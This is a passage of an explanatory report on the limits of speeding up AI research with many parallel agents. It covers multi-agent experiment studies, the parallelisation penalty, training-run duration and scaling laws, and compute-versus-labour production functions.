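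SkyPilot's headline result is that an agent with 16 GPUs reached its best score in about 8 hours, compared with a simulated 72 hours for an agent with one GPU. The company was testing its own software and has a commercial interest in reporting a large speedup. At 10 experiments an hour, 72 hours is enough for 720 experiments, so the comparison seems to assume that the agent with one GPU would need about as many experiments as the agent with 16. The agent with one GPU might need fewer, because it could choose each experiment using all the earlier results. It might also get stuck and never reach 0.974.

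### Eight agents that never wait for one another

One agent managed all the GPUs in the SkyPilot run, whereas *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) gives each GPU its own agent. A central program stores every finished solution with its score. When an agent becomes free, the program gives it one of the better solutions to improve or, 15% of the time, two solutions to combine. The agent can run small experiments and fix bugs before it submits the result.

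The agents work asynchronously, so none of them has to wait for the others to finish a round. This saves a lot of time when some jobs take minutes and others take hours. Throughput rose in proportion to the number of GPUs, so eight ran about eight times as many experiments as one.

To test whether the extra experiments led to better models, the researchers used 30 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction models. Each score is the agent's average position on the human leaderboards, from 0 for last place to 100 for first. The agents in all but the last row used Gemini 3.0 Pro.

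| Set-up | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 GPUs, no sharing of solutions | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| 8 GPUs, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

Eight GPUs scored slightly higher after 3 hours than one GPU did after 24. Both had used 24 GPU-hours, so working in parallel gave the full eightfold speedup in this case. The eight-GPU lead grew to 7.5 points at 144 GPU-hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think a single agent tends to get stuck improving one kind of solution, while eight agents keep working on several kinds.

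Doubling the number of GPUs from four to eight made almost no difference after the first few hours, although it doubled the number of experiments. The standard errors in the table are about 3.5 points, so there may have been a small benefit. The scale also makes late progress look slower than it is, because each point near the top means beating stronger competitors. Even so, switching to a better language model added 9.7 points at 24 hours, compared with 0.6 from the last four GPUs.

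The row without sharing resembles the best-of-n calculation. Eight agents started from scratch each time, without seeing earlier solutions, and submitted the best solution any of them had produced. Their best score rose quickly for a few hours, then levelled off at about the score that one agent on a single GPU reached by building on its own earlier work. The seven extra GPUs made the search faster but didn't improve the final result.

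The researchers also removed other parts of the system. Replacing the agents with single requests to the language model lowered the score by 5.5 points at 3 hours but only 2.3 at 72. Without the guard against misleading scores, running the system for 72 hours instead of 24 brought no improvement.

They also fitted a formula to the results for one, two, four and eight agents:

P = 100 · g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 · log(2.631t + 1) · log(4.854N + 1)

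P is the score, N the number of agents and t the time in hours, with logarithms to base 10. The formula puts the score after 72 hours at 63 with one agent, 78 with eight and 81 with sixteen. The researchers chose a formula with diminishing returns built in, so it can't prove that returns diminish, but it follows the measured scores closely. By the same formula, the best number of agents grows with the square root of the budget in GPU-hours, so a team with four times the budget would do best to run twice as many agents for twice as long.

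Kaggle contests may exaggerate the value of extra tries. Many winning solutions are public, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that a longer search may give the model more chances to recall one. The contests also supply the problem and the score. An agent needs some skill to benefit from parallel work, as Garikaparthi and colleagues found when they let their ResearchGym agent start several jobs at once.

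### Sharing results and dividing the work

AIRA2's agents share finished solutions through a central program. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team that also shares plans and failures and has no central planner. In its standard form, three agents called analysts propose experiments and six others run them. All nine can read a log of every experiment, a forum and lists of dead ends.

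The rules are designed to prevent duplicate work. Other agents can criticise a proposal on the forum before anyone spends computing power on it. Approved experiments go into a queue, and a lock prevents two agents from claiming the same one. An analyst must make two proposals at a time, in different directions, and may return to a dead end only if it explains what would be different this time. The agents decide for themselves how to split into teams. If about ten experiments in a row bring no improvement, they reopen the discussion and can regroup.

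On the autoresearch task, the team reached an error of 0.978 after 34 experiments, while a single agent with the same language model needed 65. This comparison counts experiments instead of hours, so it measures how well the agents chose what to test. The team's advantage disappeared when both searches ran for longer. The team finished at 0.9777 after 71 experiments and the single agent at 0.9773 after 83, a difference smaller than the variation in scores between runs of identical code.

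The team did better in a second test, which started from a recipe it had already improved. It recorded seven further improvements in 93 experiments, although one was only a corrected score for the starting recipe. The single agent found none in 100 experiments and never proposed the change that gave the team its first success.

Gao and colleagues then cut off communication, so that each agent could see only its own results. With the same total computing power, the error on the autoresearch task rose from 0.9777 to 0.9833. The score on a biology task about signals between cells fell from 0.924 to 0.435, while the score on a task that involved predicting a drug side effect hardly changed. In another version, the agents shared everything but had to stay in teams set in advance, and their error on the autoresearch task was also 0.9833. Sharing results seems to have helped on that task only when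 the agents could also change who worked on what, though each version ran only once.

Larger teams did not reliably do better. The researchers tried teams of 2, 4, 9 and 14 agents on three tasks, and the team of 14 never came first. On autoresearch, the three smaller teams tied. On a task about how strongly variants of a coronavirus protein bind to human cells, the score fell steadily from 0.874 with two agents to 0.506 with 14. Gao and colleagues list signs that a team has grown too large, including duplicate proposals and agents repeatedly discovering the same dead end.

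They also measured the time saved by adding GPUs to a team of fixed size. On the autoresearch task, one experiment took an average of 9.7 minutes with one GPU, 6.4 with two and 4.4 with four, so four GPUs were only 2.18 times as fast as one. Extra GPUs did not shorten the time the agents spent reasoning. By Amdahl's law, the team could spread about 70% of the work across GPUs, so even an unlimited number would make it only about 3.3 times faster. AIRA2 avoided this limit by giving each GPU its own agent, so no GPU had to wait for a shared round of discussion. Gao and colleagues expect a similar change to help their system.

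### Nine researchers with different starting points

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel on a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The problem is how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can label the training examples. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weaker model, and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels.

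Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. But the problem suited the agents unusually well, because a computer could score every attempt and they could submit as many as they liked. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also reports that the agents' best method brought no statistically significant improvement when the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

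The experiment is more informative about how to divide the work. Each agent had its own workspace but could post findings to a shared forum and copy other agents' code. Each also began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as changing how much weight to give each training example. When the researchers left out these suggestions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, especially one in which a model learns from its own answers. They made slower progress and reached a lower final score, though it was still almost three times the human score.

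Agents did worse when they were given more detailed instructions. Those that had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing did less well than those that could begin with a small test of the idea. In early trials, Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance. Many of the ideas were similar. Others sounded good but didn't work, and the agents kept working on them even after they failed.

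The early trials also compared three ways of sharing findings. Agents could search a database by keyword, send questions to a remote search tool, or keep a copy of every finding in their own workspace. Local copies worked best because the agents could browse them and find results they would not have known to look for.

Results are less useful if they arrive late. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three groups of agents worked as separate laboratories and shared their findings as papers. Together they reached higher accuracy sooner than one laboratory alone, but cost about three times as much ($280 instead of $92). Some of the extra money paid for duplicate work, because a laboratory could start testing an idea before learning that another was already testing something similar.

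Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Anthropic adds that testing many ideas might make up for a lack of research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas are worth testing. Both suggestions are more convincing when agents can test ideas independently. Training runs in this experiment took up to two hours, so in a few hours agents could build on earlier results only a few times.

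### The parallelisation penalty

Economists summarise these losses in a single number, λ (lambda). They assume that N researchers working at once contribute as much as N^λ researchers would if no effort were wasted. Nothing is lost if λ is 1, but at lower values each additional researcher contributes less than the one before.

| Number of researchers | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
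| 10 | 10 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 32 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 178 | 32 |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the number appears in an equation for the rate at which algorithms improve:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ determines how much easier or harder past progress makes it to find the next improvement. F combines experiment compute, K, with research labour, L. The penalty λ applies to F as a whole, so if λ were below 1, a company that doubled both its staff and its computing power would not double its rate of progress.

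There is little evidence for any particular value of λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, taken from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who also assumed it. Historical data can't easily settle the value. The number of researchers has grown for decades, but the growth of technology hasn't sped up to match. This could mean that additional researchers get in one another's way, or that new ideas have become harder to find. If technology has grown at a steady rate, we can infer only the ratio of these two effects from the data. A λ of 1 fits if ideas are quickly becoming harder to find, and a λ of 0.75 fits if this is happening more slowly.

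Experiments with AI agents can separate the two explanations by comparing one agent working on a problem for 24 hours with eight agents working on it for three hours. The total effort is the same, so if the eight do worse, the cause is parallel work and not the growing difficulty of the problem. In AIRA2, the eight did at least as well, which corresponds to a λ of about 1 for a team of that size.

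Gao and colleagues' results point to a lower value. They estimated that a team of two agents would need about 26 cycles of work to finish the autoresearch task and a team of nine about 8. The team of nine would therefore be 3.25 times as fast with 4.5 times as many agents, which gives a λ of about 0.78. The estimate assumes that the agents work at the same time, but in the actual runs they took turns. It is also based on only one run for each team. The team of 14 finished with a worse score, so no value of λ describes its results.

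A single value may not fit all kinds of research either. When 16 machines test 16 settings that the researcher needs to know about anyway, λ is 1. In the interval search, 16 machines were four times as fast as one, so λ was 0.5. In the best-of-n calculation, going from 10 tries per round to 100 makes each round only 1.6 times as productive, so λ is about 0.2. A laboratory does all these kinds of work, and the mix changes as it adds researchers and runs out of independent tests.

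### Would copies that share everything do better?

Human researchers often duplicate work because they don't know what others are doing, and new colleagues need months or years of training. Copies of an AI system start with the same knowledge and can read one another's code and logs immediately. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) accepts that this could make AI researchers much easier to coordinate than people. He expects the switch from human to AI researchers to cause a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work at once.

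The copies' similarity also makes them less useful to one another. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Anthropic's nine agents shared a forum and still converged on similar ideas until the researchers gave each one a different starting point in the form of a vague suggestion. Nine such suggestions are easy to write, but a company with a million agents would need another source of variety. Trammell thinks more training could eventually make a team of AI systems more varied than a human team, though he considers their present lack of variety a severe limitation.

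Sharing knowledge also doesn't remove the need to do some steps in sequence. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory produce each robot more cheaply. However many engineers join the project, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. The formula with λ doesn't include this limit. With a λ of 0.75, it implies that a field with 10,000 times as many researchers would progress 1,000 times as fast and complete a year's work in about nine hours, even if a single experiment took four days.

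Trammell therefore proposes that there is a limit to how much research effort a field can use at once. Better tools for dividing and combining work, such as a shared experiment log or a simulator that lets engineers test many changes without stopping the factory, can raise this limit. He writes that researchers have barely studied how high the limit is. To measure it, he suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could then see at what group size the agents start mostly repeating one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

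A company can also use its computing power to make each AI researcher think faster instead of running more copies. With a λ of 0.75 and no penalty for speed, the 30 copies in Forethought's thought experiment, each thinking 30 times faster than a human, would contribute as much as 385 people working without any loss. Running 900 copies at human speed would contribute as much as 164. Faster thinking is worth more because it also shortens the steps that must happen in sequence, except waiting for experiments to finish.

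## How long a single experiment takes

Most experiments in AI research are training runs. More chips can shorten a run, but only up to a point, because part of the work has to happen in order.

### The arithmetic of a training run

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores what it learns in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter. The prediction takes a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to change the parameter takes four more. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens,

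time = 6 × N × D / R

where R is the number of useful operations per second that all the chips do together. Time that chips spend waiting for data lowers R.

Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. One chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take 300,000 seconds, or 83 hours. Sixty-four such chips would take 1.3 hours if they lost no time coordinating.

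A common rule of thumb for getting the lowest error from a fixed amount of computation is to train a model on 20 tokens of text per parameter. Under this rule, a model ten times as large is also trained on ten times as much text, so training it takes 100 times as much computation.

| Parameters | Tokens | One chip | 64 chips, perfect scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 50 minutes | 47 seconds |
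| 1 billion | 20 billion | 83 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 347 days | 5.4 days |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 95 years | 1.5 years |

The formula also implies that 4,096 chips could train the one-billion-parameter model in 73 seconds. In practice they would take much longer.

### Why more chips stop helping

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of text and adjust the model's parameters, and the steps must run one after another. Training on 20 billion tokens in batches of 400,000 takes 50,000 steps. If each step takes one second, the run lasts about 14 hours. Extra chips can shorten it only by reducing the number of steps or the time each one takes.

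Larger batches reduce the number of steps. A batch is only a small sample of text, so it gives a rough estimate of how the parameters should change. Doubling a small batch improves the estimate enough to halve the number of steps. Once the estimate is precise, though, more text per step adds little. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained hundreds of language models and found that an existing formula described this trade-off well:

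tokens needed = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

steps needed = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

B is the batch size. D_min is the smallest number of tokens that can reach a given error, and S_min is the smallest number of steps that can reach it. At the critical batch size, B_crit, the run needs 2 × D_min tokens and 2 × S_min steps.

| Batch size ÷ critical size | Tokens ÷ minimum | Steps ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|
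| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

Suppose a team has enough chips to keep the time per step constant. Raising the batch from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size makes the run 5.5 times faster and uses less than twice as much text. Another tenfold increase makes it only 1.8 times faster and uses 5.5 times as much text.

Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and doesn't depend on the size of the model. The minimum number of steps therefore also grows roughly with the square root, so training on 100 times as many tokens raises the minimum about tenfold.

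Many runs could still use larger batches. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), researchers trained a model on 10.4 billion tokens at batch sizes from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The largest batch cut the number of steps from about 40,000 to about 5,000 and changed the error by no more than 0.004. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports that the critical size also changes within a run, starting near zero, rising quickly and then leveling off. By starting with small batches and enlarging them, the researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model in 43% fewer steps than the original run and reached a slightly lower error.

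The other option is to shorten each step by dividing it among more chips, which then have to exchange data. In the simplest arrangement, every chip has a copy of the model and processes part of the batch. Before the next step, each chip must receive about two numbers for every parameter in the model. Adding chips reduces the arithmetic each one does but not the data it receives, so communication eventually takes most of the time. A team can also give each chip a few of the model's layers, but each layer needs the output of the one before, so chips have to wait for each other.

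*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how far companies could push these methods in a three-month run. With the hardware of the time, chips would start spending much more time waiting once a run exceeded about 10²⁸ operations, about 100 times the largest run then completed. Above about 10³¹ operations, a run could not finish in three months, because even short messages take time to arrive and the steps and layers must run in sequence. These are theoretical estimates, and larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers would raise the limits. A run that had to finish in a day would reach these limits at a much smaller size.

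### Training and testing on long tasks

After a model has learned to predict text, companies usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a set of problems, an evaluator scores the attempts, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. The improved model then makes the next set of attempts.

A model writes one token at a time, so a long answer takes a long time however many chips are available. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports that writing the attempts takes between about half and more than 90% of the time in each training step. In the standard arrangement, the step can't finish until the slowest attempt does. According to *DARTS* (2026), a small fraction of problems produce attempts that are often more than 5 to 10 times the median length.

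*SortedRL* (2026) gives a typical time of 15 to 20 minutes for one round of attempts by a leading reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. A thousand rounds would take 10 to 14 days. In an experiment described in *TAILROLL* (2026), a full training step took 976 seconds on average, and 3,135 seconds with the maximum answer length raised to 16,000 tokens. The paper's method for handling the slowest attempts saved about a fifth of the time in both cases.

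Some systems start the next round before the slowest attempts have finished. This keeps the chips busy, but the model learns partly from attempts by an older version of itself, which can make training less effective. Gholipour and colleagues compared 80 methods for making this stage more efficient, and only 12 were reported to both reduce the compute per attempt and increase what the model learns from each one. A method that shortens every step may therefore need more steps to reach the same result.

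The wait grows when the model has to use tools. If a task includes an hour-long training run, each attempt takes at least an hour. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* describes a move towards tasks, such as scientific or robotics work, where feedback can take hours or days. *KLong* (2026) trained an agent on very long tasks by starting with a short time limit and raising it in stages.

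The model also learns less per token from long attempts. A pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit of information, whether the attempt took a minute or a day. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the longest chains of reasoning yield less than one bit per 10,000 tokens.

Tests of finished models take longer for similar reasons. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind its original measure of AI capability took people eight hours or less, and that METR needed new tasks as models improved. Measuring how long people need for a 40-hour task takes someone a working week. Agents can attempt many tasks at once, but the test still takes as long as its slowest task. An attempt at one of the AI4AI-Bench projects could take 16 hours, including the final training run.

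Goedecke's *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* considers why these delays have had so little visible effect. One possible reason is that attempts at different problems don't depend on one another, so a company with enough chips can run thousands at once and finish them all in the time the longest one takes. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

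### Ways to avoid the full run

A researcher can often learn what she needs from a smaller model. Training a model with 100 million parameters takes 50 minutes on a single chip, compared with 83 hours for a model ten times as large. The result is useful only if it also holds for the larger model.

Scaling laws help her predict whether it will. These are formulas that researchers fit to a series of small runs and then use to estimate the results of larger ones. A common form is

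error = E + a / N^α + b / D^β

where E is the error that would remain at any scale, and the other terms are the errors due to the limited size of the model and the limited amount of text. In the models that Bergsma and colleagues trained, α was 0.313, so ten times as many parameters roughly halved the second term.

Suppose the researcher compares two recipes at three small scales. The table gives the part of the error that more computation could remove.

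| Computation | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 (predicted) | 0.41 | 0.33 |

If she ran only the smallest test, she would choose recipe A. All three tests together suggest that recipe B improves faster and will be clearly better at large scale. But a small error in the estimated rate of improvement becomes a large error in the prediction when she extrapolates a hundredfold.

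Bergsma and colleagues used small runs to fit a law for weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. The law still held for a run that needed 1,000 times as much computation as one of the small runs. Other laws have failed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential law from 2020 that set the amount of training text too low for large models, partly because it was based only on small ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the 2022 correction, known as the Chinchilla law, was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much computing power by 2023.

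A researcher can also stop weak runs early. In a method called successive halving, she starts many runs, drops the worse half after a short time, lets the others train for twice as long in total, and repeats this until one is left. With 16 recipes and a full run of 16 hours, the rounds would look like this:

| Round | Recipes still training | Total hours each has trained | Machine-hours used in the round |
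|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 8 |

On one machine, the search takes 48 hours, compared with 256 for training every recipe in full. On 16 machines, both take 16 hours because the winning recipe still has to complete its run, but the search frees most of the machines for other experiments.

Successive halving can also discard the best recipe if it starts slowly. Suppose one of the 16 recipes keeps the learning rate high for longer, as in the researcher's original idea. The error often falls sharply when the rate comes down near the end of training, so this recipe could be dropped after an hour even though it would have had the lowest error after 16 hours.

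### Do small improvements survive at large scale?

Small experiments can speed up research only as far as their results carry over to large models. Karpathy's changes carried over to a larger model, but the best method found by Anthropic's agents brought no significant improvement.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the most important improvements need a lot of computing power to develop and verify. He and his colleagues separated improvements that help at every scale from those that help mainly at large scale. Three of the first kind together helped a model with 165 million parameters as much as 3.5 times the computing power would have. He estimates that the transformer was equivalent to 10 to 50 times the computing power at large scale, and that improvements that depend on scale account for perhaps 99% of the total gain. He also cites multi-query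 attention, which saves memory. It seemed to offer little when researchers tested it on small models in 2019, but became important as models grew.

In a discussion of the essay *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* on the forum LessWrong, a critic replied that the three largest advances it identifies all began at tiny scale. The critic added that Josephson's experiments provide no evidence on whether the gains depend on scale. Josephson acknowledges that he used one small model and relied on published work to classify the improvements.

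Gundlach and colleagues tested the question more directly by training models of several sizes. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design that came before it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The researchers estimate that it would have needed about 77 times as much at the scale of 2017's leading models. Most of the other changes they tested, such as newer ways to represent a word's position, gave about the same benefit at every scale.

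They estimated that these changes and a few others had improved efficiency by a factor of 3,360 by 2023. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Small improvements also overlapped, so the measured gain over the LSTM was a factor of 7.9, not the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

These results support Josephson's view that the largest gains depend on scale, but not his view that finding them requires a lot of computing power. The growing advantage was already visible in transformers with at most 29 million parameters, so a team that had the idea could have discovered its value with a series of small runs. However, Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design had succeeded. A team choosing among hundreds of new ideas would also find some that looked just as good in small tests but failed at larger scale.

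Small models are less useful for studying abilities they don't have. In comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one reader doubted that anyone could have developed tool use or reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, because such models are too weak to show whether the methods work. Another reader guessed that leading companies test new algorithms with at least a hundredth of the compute used in the final run. If the final run takes three months, a test using a hundredth of its compute takes about a day on the whole cluster or nine days on a tenth of it. Researchers may therefore have to follow weeks of small experiments with a larger test, and faster coding can't remove the wait for its results.

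Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the dependence on scale could be a bottleneck for automated research, but that its overall effect is unclear. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that it could support an argument for or against very rapid progress.

### The slow corporations argument

*Slow corporations* asks how much faster algorithms would improve if AI took over all AI research. It compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing power but different amounts of working time and staff.

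| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Today's median at a leading company | Similar to a leading company that has hired rapidly | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips × years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

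AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times faster than people, so one calendar year of work is like 50 years for them.

The author guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of its year or less. If losing so much time and staff makes a company ten times slower, gaining at least as much should make it about ten times faster. The author's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would be 20 times faster, partly because it gains more staff than SlowCorp loses. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would struggle but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why today's companies happen to be at the point where more research labour stops helping.

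One explanation is that staff and computing power each depend on the other to be useful. A farm with 100 times less water grows much less wheat, but one with 100 times more water may grow hardly any extra. The author doubts that this matters much, because the computing power available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years without becoming useless for lack of researchers. A reader replied that researchers had years to adapt their methods to that growth. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher and only a week to use them, which is too short for an ordinary large training run. If AI research had always worked under those conditions, its methods would be very different, and the reader had no intuition about how fast it would progress.

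Other readers thought that so many AI researchers would duplicate one another's work, and one considered a factor of 10 more likely than 20. The author answered that even with a harsh parallelisation penalty (λ = 0.4), 50 times as many researchers would be as productive as about five times as many, and they would still think 50 times faster.

The comparison also leaves out how long experiments take. The author asks readers to ignore any advantage AutomatedCorp would get from running a computation for many years, since it really has only one year. But it is hard to imagine SlowCorp's week without also imagining that it has time for very few experiments in sequence. Part of the guessed tenfold slowdown may come from running so few experiments in sequence, and faster thinking would not fix that.

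At a research speed-up of 20, AutomatedCorp would have to make a year's progress in about 18 days. In that time it could run only four experiments of four days each, one after another, compared with 91 in a year. To fit in all 91, each experiment would have to be 20 times shorter. If AutomatedCorp used the same chips and trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, it could do this with models about 4.5 times smaller, since computation grows with the square of model size. A 20-fold cut in computation is well within the range over which Bergsma and colleagues' law held, so the speed-up is plausible for research that small models can support. It is much less plausible for reinforcement learning on tasks that take hours or days, or for ideas that work only in the most capable models.

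## How computing power limits the number of experiments

AutomatedCorp, the imaginary company in *Slow corporations*, has only one chip for each of its AI researchers. An 83-hour training run on that chip would seem like almost six months to researchers who think 50 times faster than people. The researchers could pool their chips to finish each run sooner, but the company would not finish any more runs in a year, because that number depends on how many chips it has and how much computation each run needs.

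Experiments already take up most of the computing power that AI companies use for research and development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) list the work that comes before a company trains its next main model, including experiments at various scales, making synthetic training data, and training models it never releases. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs.

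### Agents and experiments share the same chips

Agents also run on chips, which leaves fewer for experiments. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips for research and each agent occupies one. With 100 agents, 900 chips are left for experiments, or nine per agent. With 500 agents, 500 chips are left, or one per agent. The company then has five times as much research labour but only a little more than half as much compute for experiments.

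Agents are using a growing share of research compute. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share used to run coding models inside the company grew 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it may still be small. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any company spends on running AI for research.

Companies can also buy more chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A company can start more copies of an agent in minutes, but new data centres take much longer to build. Much of the debate therefore concerns a simplified case in which research labour grows enormously and the number of chips stays the same.

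### A production function with a ceiling

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine to make an output. A common one for AI research is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). If it is 0.5, for example, and researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use 0.5% more compute per researcher. Plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute when the elasticity is above one, but when it is below one (ρ is negative), the scarcer input limits progress.

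To see the limit, measure everything relative to today, so that K, L and Y all start at 1. Keep K at 1 and let L grow. With ρ = −0.2, a thousandfold increase in labour shrinks L^ρ to 0.25, and a millionfold increase shrinks it to 0.06. As labour becomes infinite, the labour term disappears and leaves

Y = α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights (α = 0.5), the ceiling is 0.5^(−5) = 32, so even an infinite number of researchers would make progress only 32 times faster. With ρ = −0.4, the ceiling falls to 2^2.5, or about 5.7.

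| Research labour | Pace with ρ = 0 | Pace with ρ = −0.2 | Pace with ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Infinite | No limit | 32 | 5.7 |

The formula also shows how SlowCorp could lose more from having few researchers than AutomatedCorp gains from having many. With ρ = −0.2, dividing the amount of labour by 100 makes progress about 17 times slower, but multiplying it by 100 makes progress only 6 times faster.

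The weight α can matter as much as ρ. If a company divides its budget efficiently, α equals the share of its research spending that goes to compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts that share between 59% and 75% for recent leading companies and uses two thirds as its central figure. With α at two thirds and ρ at −0.2, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6. Even with ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling, a thousandfold increase in labour would speed up progress by a factor of 10 instead of 32.

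The ceiling rises in proportion to compute, so a company with a ceiling of 32 would raise it to 96 by tripling its chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, treating the ceiling as fixed would be inaccurate over any period longer than a few months.

The same formula suggests how a company should divide its chips between experiments and agents. Assume that agents do all the research and that ρ is −0.2 with equal weights. If each agent chip provides q times as much research labour as it does now, the best ratio of experiment chips to agent chips is q^(1/6). At first, when q is 1, the company should split its chips equally. As agents improve, experiments become the scarcer input, so the agents' share of the chips should fall to a third when they are 64 times as productive and to an eleventh when they are a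 million times as productive.

OpenAI has recently moved compute in the other direction, but its agents have been taking over work from people, which this calculation leaves out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models that replacement by distinguishing between agents that do the same tasks with less compute and agents that can do tasks only people could do before. It leaves how to divide chips between agents and experiments to future research.

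### Two opposite estimates from four companies

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first estimate of the elasticity for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for each year the company was active between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, compute prices from GPU rental rates, and training compute from Epoch AI.

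Their method uses changes in prices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute will buy much more of it per researcher. They therefore fitted

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means that when the relative price of compute halves, companies use six times as much of it per employee. By this estimate, labour and compute are good substitutes, and a shortage of chips need not put a ceiling on progress.

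The baseline model treats a given amount of compute as equally useful whatever the size of a company's main models. Whitfill and Wu's second model assumes that a larger main model requires larger experiments. It replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning those close in size to the company's largest training runs:

E = x × K/T

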